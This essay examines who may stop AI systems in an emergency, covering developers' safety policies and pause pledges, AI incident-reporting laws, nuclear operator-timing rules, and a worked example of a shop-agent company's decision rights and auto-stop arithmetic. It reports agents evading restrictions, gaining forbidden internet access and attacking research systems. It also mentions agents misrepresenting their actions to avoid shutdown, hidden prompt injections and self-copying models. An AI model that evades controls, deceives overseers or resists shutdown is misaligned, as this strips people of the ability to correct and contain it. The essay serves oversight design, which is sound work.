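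The statement also covers only the decision to use the weapons. A government could honour it while relying on fully automated warning systems, and its leader might then have a few minutes to act on a false report, as Rogers did. A stronger commitment would require a second, independent warning system to confirm an attack before anyone asked the leader to decide. But a government that fears losing its missiles in a first strike may be unwilling to wait for confirmation.

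## What AI developers' policies and the law fix in advance

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly write their own limits, judge for themselves whether they have reached them, and can change them afterwards. A naval commander who signs limits for an automatic gun, by contrast, has superiors who can hold her to them. Laws in Europe and the United States now impose some duties on AI companies, but most concern what a company must report rather than who inside it must act.

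### Who assesses, who recommends and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three dangers under it: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a High threshold, at which a model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, at which it needs them even during development.

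Before OpenAI releases a model, staff test it and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, then reads a second report on how the model could cause severe harm, what would prevent this and how much risk would remain. The group can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may make it without the group, which cannot "filibuster". This makes it clear who is responsible. But the chief executive also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, so the people who might have to tell him that a release is too dangerous depend on him for their seats.

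The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above management. OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024, and it oversees major model releases, according to an update on voluntary commitments from OpenAI (2025). The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different one. This power is most useful while a decision can still be undone, because the board could withdraw a model from sale but could not undo an attack the model had already carried out. The framework sets no deadline for telling the committee about a decision.

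Outsiders can't easily check whether the people a policy relies on are still there. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times said OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 created a similar chain with different people. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw the policy and decided with the chief executive whether safeguards were good enough. Employees could report breaches anonymously. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version relies on Risk Reports, which estimate the danger from all of Anthropic's deployed models, and on a published roadmap of safety goals.

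Anthropic's main outside check is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave the trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, and required regular briefings for the trust. The trust therefore doesn't have to rely on management's account of a risk. But a review takes time, so this power is of little use once a model is attacking someone.

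The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, since revised, was less specific. When a model came close to a dangerous capability, the response plan went for approval to corporate bodies "such as" the company's AGI Safety Council. An employee could not tell from this wording which body had the final say. Google DeepMind also said it aimed to inform governments if a model posed a serious risk to public safety that the company had not brought under control, but it set no deadline.

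### Rules for a release and rules for an emergency

These procedures are designed for a product launch, when a company can wait for the right people to read a report. OpenAI's framework has only a short paragraph on risks that develop quickly. Staff can ask the Safety Advisory Group for a "fast track", and its chair should coordinate an immediate response with the company's leaders. The paragraph does not set a time limit, provide a deputy for the chair, or specify whether the model keeps running in the meantime.

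OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes emergencies in more detail, summarising an internal incident response plan. OpenAI (2026) published the framework on 28 May to explain how its practices fit new laws. Under this plan, a warning can come from monitoring software, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then decide whether it counts as an AI safety incident, rate its severity and notify the "appropriate internal teams". Response teams look for the cause and contain the harm, and the company reports to the authorities if the law requires it.

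The summary does not name anyone with the right to stop a model, and it contains no internal deadline or default action. The full plan may be more precise, but events suggest that it left much undecided. OpenAI published the summary around the time an internal team first noticed its agents' message board. A month later, on-call staff advised that the hacking test could continue, and after the July break-in OpenAI was still planning to decide who could pause work.

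The framework names OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited as responsible for complying with the European code of practice. Regulators can therefore see which company to pursue, but this doesn't establish whom an engineer should contact in an emergency.

The thresholds for harm also suit releases better than emergencies. The *Frontier Governance Framework* concentrates on risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, a threshold far below the one in the *Preparedness Framework*. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody and probably did far less than $1 billion of damage. A high threshold makes sense for deciding which capabilities deserve months of study, but a company that waited for anything like 50 deaths before stopping an agent would have waited too long. OpenAI's internal plan does cover a broader range of incidents.

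Developers also differ on emergency drills. In 2025 OpenAI "deprioritized" safety drills in favour of continuous red-teaming, in which people attack the company's own safeguards to find weaknesses. Red-teaming can show that a filter fails, but it doesn't show whether the night staff know who may shut down a training run. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to write procedures and run exercises for emergency measures, including pausing training and restricting access to a deployed model.

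### Can a company tie its own hands?

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster used the story of Ulysses to explain how people bind themselves. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. Elster argued that people bind themselves by setting up something outside their own minds, such as the rope and the crew, that will hold when they want to give in, and that a firm resolution is not enough.

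The American economist Thomas Schelling was more interested in how binding oneself affects other people. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that giving up options can strengthen one's position. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees this may decide not to attack. This works only if others can see the commitment and believe that it is hard to undo.

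A policy that a company can change whenever it likes does badly on both tests. In 2023 Anthropic undertook to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The company's own record shows how its policy then changed:

- In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that it wanted to avoid rushed tests.
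- In May 2025 it narrowed the list of thieves that one of its security standards had to keep out, by excluding sophisticated insiders. It called the revision minor. Eight days later it applied the standard to a new model for the first time.
- In February 2026 it dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

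Some of these changes may have been improvements. Anthropic said that the three-day delay had produced better tests, which is plausible. But an outsider can't easily tell a sensible correction from a weakening of the rule when the same company writes the rule, judges whether it has complied and decides when to change it.

Anthropic had serious reasons for the rewrite. When it announced the new version, the company said it had learned about the policy's shortcomings as well as its benefits. Two weeks earlier, it had written that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. A promise to stop at a threshold is hard to keep if nobody can tell whether a model has reached it.

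Competition was the other difficulty. If a rival is three months behind and Anthropic pauses for six, the rival will have been ahead for three months by the time Anthropic resumes. If the rival is less careful, the pause may have made the world more dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get there first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely.

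However, competition was always the most likely reason for wanting to break the pledge. If Anthropic would keep it only while comfortably ahead, the pledge applied mainly when it was easiest to keep. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also criticises Anthropic's wider strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and its rivals copy them. Thezvi thinks Anthropic's position at the front also encourages the others to race towards more dangerous systems, and that even its own standards are far too low.

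About five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Being free to pause is the opposite of committing in advance to do so, but Anthropic did use that freedom. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that at the end of November 2026 the company announced it would pause the general release of new advanced models. It also moved the start of its next training run from November to January. Its shares had begun trading eleven days before the announcement.

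This is good evidence that Anthropic's present leaders will accept a costly delay when no rule forces them to. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. The delay is much weaker evidence of what they would do if a rival were about to overtake them, or of what their successors would do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a stricter rule on paper. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI decides what qualifies, so it can end the halt by writing a standard. A critic similarly argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the document "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

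OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite was still under way on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused some of its training that August, as the rule would suggest, but it had also just dealt with the Hugging Face break-in, so the rule may not have been the reason.

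The framework also lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Publishing these conditions in advance is better than revising the policy quietly, but if every company adopted the same exception, the least careful developer would set the minimum level of protection for all the others.

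### What would make a promise hold

Suppose a promised pause would cost a company $3 billion in delayed sales, while breaking the promise would cost it $500 million in lost trust. If the company considers only money, it will break the promise. To prevent that, an outside party would have to add more than $2.5 billion to the cost of breaking it or take the decision away from the company. California's law on advanced AI allows a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, so the fine alone would make almost no difference.

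Taking the decision away from management may therefore be more promising than punishing management. A company could give a body such as Anthropic's trust the right to approve any restart after a pause, and have the software require the trustees' authorisation. The trustees would not lose money by refusing, although they might not know enough to approve a restart. A company could also promise to pause if named rivals did too. Schelling's work suggests that such a promise may be easier to keep than a promise to pause alone, provided that each company can check whether the others have paused.

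Elster later became more cautious about applying the story of Ulysses to groups, pointing out in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others rather than themselves. Similarly, executives who sign a safety policy may be binding successors who know more about the technology, so a rule that nobody can change could be a mistake. A reasonable compromise would be to let the company tighten a rule at once but loosen it only after, say, 90 days' public notice, so that it couldn't suddenly relax a security standard eight days before a launch.

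Precise rules are also easier to enforce. The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on later models. An employee could spot a breach by checking the dates. Anthropic will also extend its delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety, but an employee would find it hard to prove that the company was satisfied too easily.

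Published goals fall somewhere in between. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an automated system that finds ways round its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The system had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's reward scheme for outside testers. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October, nearly three months early. The public can see the target, the date and any changes, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company has also set a date for a policy on the speed of AI research.

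### Proving safety first

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers prepare a safety case before they start a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under the proposal, a company would have to make this case before it could start a run, whereas now someone worried about a run has to persuade the company to stop it.

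At the end of November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass one of these limits. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce this and what part governments would play.

It suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is a single number, which makes it useful as a trigger. But OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that the numbers are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI's published figures also come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Rivals are unlikely to accept a burdensome limit if only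 the company being measured can tell whether it has reached that limit.

A safety case could still be useful in an emergency if it listed its assumptions, such as that agents under test cannot reach the internet. Any evidence against that assumption would then trigger a stop, even if nobody had yet been harmed. At OpenAI, the discovery of forbidden internet access in late May 2026 would have been enough to trigger one. OpenAI's governance framework already requires the company to record the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting a risk would no longer hold. The company could make each condition a trigger and name the person who must respond.

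### What the law requires, and how soon

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest rule on human oversight. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, overrule it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Requiring authority comes close to requiring that these people have the right to decide. But both articles cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, not a developer's tests of its next model.

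It will also take effect later than planned. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Different rules apply to the most capable general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required their providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice explains how a company can comply. Companies that sign it must assign responsibility for overseeing and managing severe risks at several levels, including the board and senior executives. At OpenAI, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited provide the oversight. They can ask whether the company is prepared for an emergency, but they would not be expected to respond to one in the middle of the night.

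California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover developers of the largest models. California requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and to give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers. The two laws' reporting deadlines differ considerably.

| Law or code | Deadline for telling the authorities | Status at the end of 2026 |
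|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days after learning of a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, 2 for the most widespread or disruptive cases | Duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, but the duty to report is law |
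| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

A company could meet all of these reporting deadlines without having decided who may stop a system. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked its research systems for five and a half hours between the first alert and the order to stop. Even a 24-hour deadline would not have shortened that delay. The reports also go to public authorities, so they don't guarantee a prompt warning to the company under attack.

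The deadlines may still improve decisions indirectly. To show that it reported on time, a company needs a record of when it learned of the incident, and its staff will know that a regulator may read that record. But a deadline that starts on discovery can make people reluctant to call something an incident. To avoid this, a company could let someone who would lose nothing by stopping classify incidents.

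A company must also decide whose knowledge of an incident starts the deadline. If an AI tool flags a break-in on Friday night and the first lawyer reads the alert on Monday, more than 48 hours may have passed. A cautious company would count from the alert, because a regulator may later do the same.

Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei writes that it also advocated steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. If the companies keep to the accord, more people outside the management chain will hear about problems. But being able to inspect a company's controls does not give an auditor the right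 to pause a model.

### Testing the triggers on real cases

A duty to report an incident depends on how "incident" is defined. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, developed eight criteria for escalation, drawing on rules from AI law, public health, finance and nuclear safety. They arranged the criteria in a flowchart with three results. A case may need international coordination ("escalate"), call for sharing information or offering support ("alert"), or need no international response ("discard").

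The first step in the flowchart is to determine whether AI was a cause. Some events then escalate at once, even if nobody has been harmed: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and a developer's loss of control. In other cases, escalation depends on how severe the harm is and whether it spreads across borders. Incidents with the same underlying cause count together, and a near miss can produce an alert.

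Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents, including a state-sponsored hacking campaign and a flood of sexualised fake images. The flowchart escalated five, led to alerts for two and discarded three. In one discarded case, which is particularly relevant to authority inside a company, OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The flowchart discarded the case because AI had not caused the attack. It was built to find harm caused by AI, so it could not detect a failure to pass on a warning.

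The tests also showed that most triggers in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 apply only after harm has happened. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. A developer can detect a theft long before it can find out what the thief did with the model, so waiting for confirmed harm misses the period when a response would do the most good. Gomez and colleagues identify one trigger in SB 53 that applies earlier, when a model deceives its developer to escape controls.

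Judging each incident alone is another weakness. The message board in May, the port sweep in June and the Artifactory outage in July might each have looked manageable to OpenAI's staff. Together they showed agents repeatedly using the same program to get round their restrictions. European rules already require financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. An AI developer could adopt the same rule, but somebody would need access to all the reports to notice the connection.

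Some legal thresholds are too vague to use quickly, and others are too high. An engineer can't easily tell whether an incident infringes "fundamental rights", while a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage leaves out many serious cases. The financial rules use several lower thresholds that staff can check during an incident, such as effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours, or losses above €100,000.

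Slow harms don't fit any of these triggers. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their condition, and there is no day when an incident began. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring the rate and escalating when it changes abnormally. If it rose from 0.07% to 0.1%, roughly 200,000 more people would show these signs each week. The developer would need to decide in advance how large a change triggers escalation, because an increase is easy to explain away once it has happened.

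Ten cases are too few to show how often the criteria would fail, and other assessors might have classified them differently. The severity scores are also hard to follow. Gomez and colleagues report that the cases involving fake images and psychological harm qualified for escalation once many small harms were counted together. But neither case reached the required level in any single category, and the scale had no rule for combining categories, so the results seem to have depended on the assessors' judgement as well as the written threshold.

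### Who would act for a government

Reports to a government are of limited use if no official knows what to do with them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers. A government would need to know who would notice, which agency would take charge, whom that agency should consult and what legal power it had to make the computers' owner shut them down. The engineer's company has to answer much the same questions, but in the government's case the people involved work for different organisations.

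Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments should prepare abilities that would be useful in many crises, instead of trying to predict the most likely one. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19.

The paper covers four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyberattacks that use AI. Each kind has eight scenarios, which combine three factors with two options each, such as whether the harm was intended. For every scenario, raters judge whether a government capability applies, whether officials could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They then rate how well it would work and what harm it might do to others.

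The researchers themselves rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities they had listed, each once or twice, so they treat the results as a demonstration of the method. They judged that in most cases a government could not use the capability in time unless it had prepared beforehand. The gap was widest for loss of control and concentration of power, because existing agencies already have some of what they would need for biological and cyber attacks.

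Bringing institutions together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. But when the researchers counted only capabilities that could decisively stop a crisis without doing great harm to others, bringing institutions together qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%. On these provisional figures, a government that had prepared only to convene the right people could respond to most AI crises but could rarely stop one. It would also need to decide in advance which official may order a company to shut down a system, and under what law.

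## Writing the arrangement for one organisation: a worked example

A company can set out in a few pages who may order a system shut down, whereas a government may need new legislation before an official can give that order. Merrow, an invented company of 300 people, runs AI agents for 400 online shops. The agents answer shoppers' messages, change orders and pay refunds. Most of their mistakes are small, but an agent that paid refunds to a thief could cost the shops $200,000 an hour.

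Merrow can start from public guidance published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) lists what an incident policy usually contains, including which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. It recommends giving everyone with a task in an incident the authority to carry it out. It leaves the names, time limits and defaults to each organisation, because the details of incident response vary too much and change too often for one document.

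### Agents, triggers and people

Merrow first lists every agent it runs, with each agent's owner, model, credentials and the systems it can reach. The list has to be complete. When OpenAI tried to end all use of one of its models, it missed one version. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other security agencies, recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys. If ten agents share a key, Merrow can't cut off one without cutting off the other nine.

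An article in SC Media suggests a test for such a list. For any credential an agent is using, the company should be able to trace within two minutes who authorised the work and which other agents passed it on. Merrow tries this on ten agents and fixes the records of any that fail.

Merrow next defines its triggers by behaviour, so that nobody has to establish a motive. It does this because an agent can do harm without an attacker and without exceeding its permissions, as a Gartner analyst points out in TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*. One trigger is 20 refunds within ten minutes to bank accounts that the shop has never paid before. Another is any attempt by an agent to read the records of a shop it isn't working for.

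Merrow then has to find people to respond. It wants one engineer and one backup on call at all hours, and nobody on call more than one week in four, so it needs eight trained people. It can probably find eight engineers, but not eight lawyers. It therefore sets longer time limits for legal decisions, which are rarely needed within minutes anyway.

Merrow pays an outside firm to have an analyst watch its alerts at night. Nelson and colleagues recommend that such contracts define the provider's authority, including whether it may switch off a service immediately. Merrow's contract lets the analyst read logs and wake either engineer, but not stop an agent.

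### The table of decision rights

The duty engineer is the incident commander until the security lead takes over and both record the handover. The chief executive signs the table below and answers for its thresholds and defaults.

| Matter | What AI may do alone | Who decides the rest | Deputy | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading logs | Search copies of activity logs, with passwords removed | Duty engineer | Backup engineer | 15 minutes each | The AI keeps to those copies |
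| Querying personal data | Count the records involved without opening them | Privacy officer | Head of legal | 2 hours each | The records stay closed |
| Revoking a credential | Revoke one agent's credential when a trigger is met | Duty engineer, for a shop's or an employee's credential | Backup engineer | 5 minutes each | Software revokes it |
| Stopping an agent | Stop one agent on the strongest triggers | Duty engineer | Backup engineer | 15 minutes each | Software stops the agent, except on the weakest triggers |
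| Notifying a customer | Draft the warning | Head of customer service | Head of operations | 4 hours in all, from the first credible evidence | The duty engineer sends a prepared warning |
| Notifying a regulator | Draft the report and track the deadline | Head of legal | Privacy officer | Half the shortest legal deadline | Outside lawyers send a provisional report |
| Restoration | Test the repair on a copy | Security lead and head of operations together | Chief technology officer, for either | None | The agent stays off |

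The AI has the most freedom where people can easily undo what it does. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the joint guidance similarly calls for human approval "where the cost of error is high", such as for system resets and the deletion of critical records.

If nobody answers, the default is to keep personal records closed but to send a warning to a shop. Merrow chose each default by asking which mistake would be easier to repair in the morning. It can open the records later, but it can't undo the disclosure once the AI's supplier has read them. Merrow can also correct a mistaken warning, while a shop that hears nothing may keep losing money all night.

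Another article in SC Media recommends that authority pass to a second named role after a set time, and that whoever holds that role know beforehand that they will own the decision and its remaining risk. Merrow asks each deputy to sign the row that names them.

Restoration has no deadline because a deadline would pressure people to restart an agent they don't yet understand. Nelson and colleagues recommend fixing the root causes and checking a restored system before it goes back into use, then monitoring it. Merrow's security lead confirms that staff have found and fixed the cause, and the head of operations confirms that the agent works.

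The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) describes a possible future AI with more power than this, which would find mislabelled training data, isolate the affected parts and restore the model before any person intervenes. Merrow adopts the book's more modest idea of designing systems so that responders can isolate the smallest faulty part. Otherwise they may have to shut everything down because they can't tell which part has failed.

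### Why nuclear plants allow operators 30 minutes

Nuclear engineers have long had to decide how quickly they can count on a person to act. Some American plants relied on operators to respond to certain faults by hand, and in 1978 the US regulator identified the need for a time criterion, according to NRC's *Item B-17*. A 1984 standard set simple timing requirements. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* explains that designers used them to decide whether operators could start a safety system or it had to start automatically.

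Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies what engineers call the 30-minute rule. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) explains that if a fault needs a response in less than about 30 minutes, the safety systems should start automatically. The plant should then stay safe for about 30 minutes without human help. Operators may act sooner, but the designer can't rely on this when showing that the plant is safe.

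Suppose an alarm at noon tells operators to open a valve, which takes them ten minutes. The designer may assume they start at 12:30 and finish at 12:40. If the reactor needs the valve open by 12:35, the design fails the test, even if a good crew would have opened it by 12:15. The designer could automate the valve or provide enough cooling water to last beyond 12:40.

The 30 minutes is a design margin based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an emergency begins, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. ONR says the figure is not based on a systematic analysis of operators' response times. If analysis shows that operators need 45 minutes to work out what to do, the designer must allow 45.

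The standards also differ in detail. ONR counts the time from when the operators learn that a safety system is needed, while the Western European regulators' association counts it from the fault itself. ONR quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency as giving example minimums of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant. The rule applies to the accidents a plant is designed to withstand. For more severe ones, ONR accepts best estimates of how long people will take. The current American standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers methods for calculating and validating the time particular actions require.

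ONR also accepts that some people can act much faster. A crane driver who hears an alarm is already at the controls, faces only a few possible faults and always responds by stopping the crane. Merrow therefore gives its engineer a stop button she can press without diagnosing the fault. Unlike the crane driver, though, she may be asleep when the alarm sounds.

Merrow copies the principle rather than the number. It works out how fast each kind of harm can happen, then checks whether a person could respond in time to prevent it. An agent that copies 5,000 customer records a minute can take a shop's entire list of 60,000 in 12 minutes. The engineer has 15 minutes to answer, so Merrow can't count on her to stop the copying in time and has software block large exports. If an agent starts writing rude replies, the problem can wait until she answers.

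Merrow also adopts ONR's rule that operators may start a safety system early but must not be able to switch it off while it is responding correctly to a continuing alarm. Similarly, Merrow's engineer may stop an agent at any time, but she can't cancel an automatic stop while the condition that caused it persists.

In a nuclear plant, the safety system is already protecting the reactor during the 30 minutes, but under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the suspicious activity may continue while staff check the alert.

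### When software should stop an agent by itself

Even when an alarm is weak, stopping an agent at once may do less harm than waiting all night for a person. Merrow can compare the two. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *h* the harm per hour, *t* the hours until an authorised person answers, and *c* the harm from a needless stop.

If the alarm is real, waiting allows *h* × *t* of harm that an immediate stop would have prevented. If it is false, stopping at once costs *c*, while waiting costs nothing because the person who answers will recognise the false alarm. After weighting each cost by its probability, software should stop the agent by itself when

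*p* × *h* × *t* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

Merrow's refund trigger has gone off 50 times, and five of the alarms were real, so *p* is about 0.1. The harm is $200,000 an hour. A needless stop costs $40,000, mostly for sorting out half-finished orders and compensating shops. The threshold for *t* is therefore (0.9 × 40,000) ÷ (0.1 × 200,000), or 1.8 hours. If only one alarm in 50 were real, *p* would be 0.02 and the threshold would be 9.8 hours.

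This calculation explains the default in the table. If the alarm goes off at 2:30 a.m., Merrow expects one of its two engineers to answer by 3:00. Half an hour is well below the 1.8-hour threshold, so the agent keeps running while the software pages them. If neither has answered by 3:00, the next authorised person may not be available until 8:00. The expected wait is now five hours, so the software should stop the agent. For the trigger that is right only 2% of the time, the threshold is longer than five hours, so the agent can run until morning.

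Under the same test, weaker evidence is enough to justify a cheaper action. Suppose that revoking the agent's access to refunds, but letting it keep answering messages, would cost $2,000 if the alarm were false. Waiting half an hour has an expected cost of $10,000 (0.1 × 200,000 × 0.5), compared with $1,800 for revoking the access (0.9 × 2,000), so the software should revoke it at once. The expected cost of a needless full stop is $36,000, so that decision can wait for the engineer. A trigger would have to be right about 29% of the time to justify a full stop without giving her half an hour to answer.

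The results are only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate them. Five real alarms out of 50 could easily come from a true rate of 4%, which would put the threshold at 4.8 hours, or 20%, which would put it at 0.8 hours. Merrow should at least take *p* from the trigger's record and not from the AI's stated confidence. Even a good record can mislead if an attacker learns to set off false alarms.

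The formula also assumes that harm accumulates at a constant rate. If the hourly rate starts at $200,000 and doubles every hour, the threshold falls from 1.8 hours to about 1.2. If the thief takes everything in the first ten minutes, stopping the agent two hours later saves nothing, and only a limit that takes effect immediately would help.

The cost of a needless stop may also grow with time. Suppose the shops lose another $10,000 for every hour that a wrongly stopped agent is off. The threshold for the 10% alarm then rises to 36,000 ÷ (20,000 − 9,000), or about 3.3 hours. For the 2% alarm, an automatic stop would not be worth it however long the wait, because each hour of stopping adds $9,800 of expected loss while each hour of waiting adds only $4,000 of expected harm.

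The most doubtful assumption is that the person who answers will be right. Suppose the engineer wrongly dismisses one real alarm in five, and the harm then continues for ten hours before anyone notices. On average this adds two hours of harm to each real alarm, which is already more than the 1.8-hour threshold. The software should then stop the agent even if she answers immediately. But stopping it helps only if she can't restart it by making the same mistake, which is another reason to require two other people to restore it.

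### Who the engineer answers to

Merrow's head of product has promised a large shop a new refund agent by Friday. If she also set the duty engineer's pay, the engineer might well hesitate to stop that agent on Thursday night. A needless stop would cost the head of product her deadline, while most of the harm from a missed alarm would fall on the shops. So the engineers on call report to the security lead, and the line runs as follows:

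analyst and AI investigator → duty engineer → security lead → chief executive

The head of product isn't in this reporting line. She can't give the engineer orders, but she can tell her what a stop would disrupt, which the engineer needs to know. Merrow also doesn't tie the security lead's bonus to sales or launch dates.

Nobody in a company of 300 is fully independent, since everyone's salary depends on sales. The chief executive has deadlines too, and could punish a security lead who stopped too many agents. Merrow therefore requires board approval to dismiss the security lead or cut their pay. It also names an outside director whom any employee can call. These protections won't help much at 2 a.m., but they may affect what people are willing to do then.

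The line also has to convey disagreement. Suppose the night analyst thinks an agent is stealing, while the duty engineer thinks it has a harmless fault. The captain of the USS Sides kept a similar doubt to himself because he assumed the Vincennes had better information. At Merrow, the analyst writes down what she would do and why, and the software displays this beside the AI's report. If the engineer still lets the agent run, the software pages the backup engineer, who can also stop it. If the backup doesn't answer within 15 minutes, the agent stops.

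Letting either of two engineers stop an agent reduces missed alarms but increases wrongful stops. Suppose each engineer would miss 20% of real alarms and wrongly stop the agent for 10% of false ones. If they judge independently, only 4% of real alarms are missed by both (0.2 × 0.2), but at least one engineer stops the agent for 19% of false alarms (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). The reduction in missed alarms will probably be smaller in practice, because both engineers read the same AI report.

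### What the AI's report must contain

The engineer has 15 minutes, so the report has to fit on a page. For an alarm about refunds, it might contain the following.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence | 31 refunds since 2:00 to accounts the shops had never paid, with links to the bank's records |
| Alternatives | A hidden instruction in a shopper's message, a fault in matching accounts, or a shop refunding a recalled product |
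| What would distinguish them | The last message the agent read before the first refund, and any recall notice from the shop |
| Uncertainty | A hidden instruction is the likeliest cause, but only 5 of the last 50 such alarms were real |
| Not examined | Messages from before midnight, and the log of one payment service that did not respond |

The evidence comes from the bank because the suspected agent's own account may be false. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. It also describes an agent that deletes firewall logs because a user asked it to and its permissions allowed it. Merrow stores the logs and the report where its agents can't change them.

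The report should document the agent's actions with what SC Media calls a decision trace, a record of what information the agent had at each step, which tool it chose and what the tool returned. The trace doesn't include the model's internal reasoning, which most products don't reveal. Some products offer a summary of that reasoning, but nobody has verified that it matches what the model computed.

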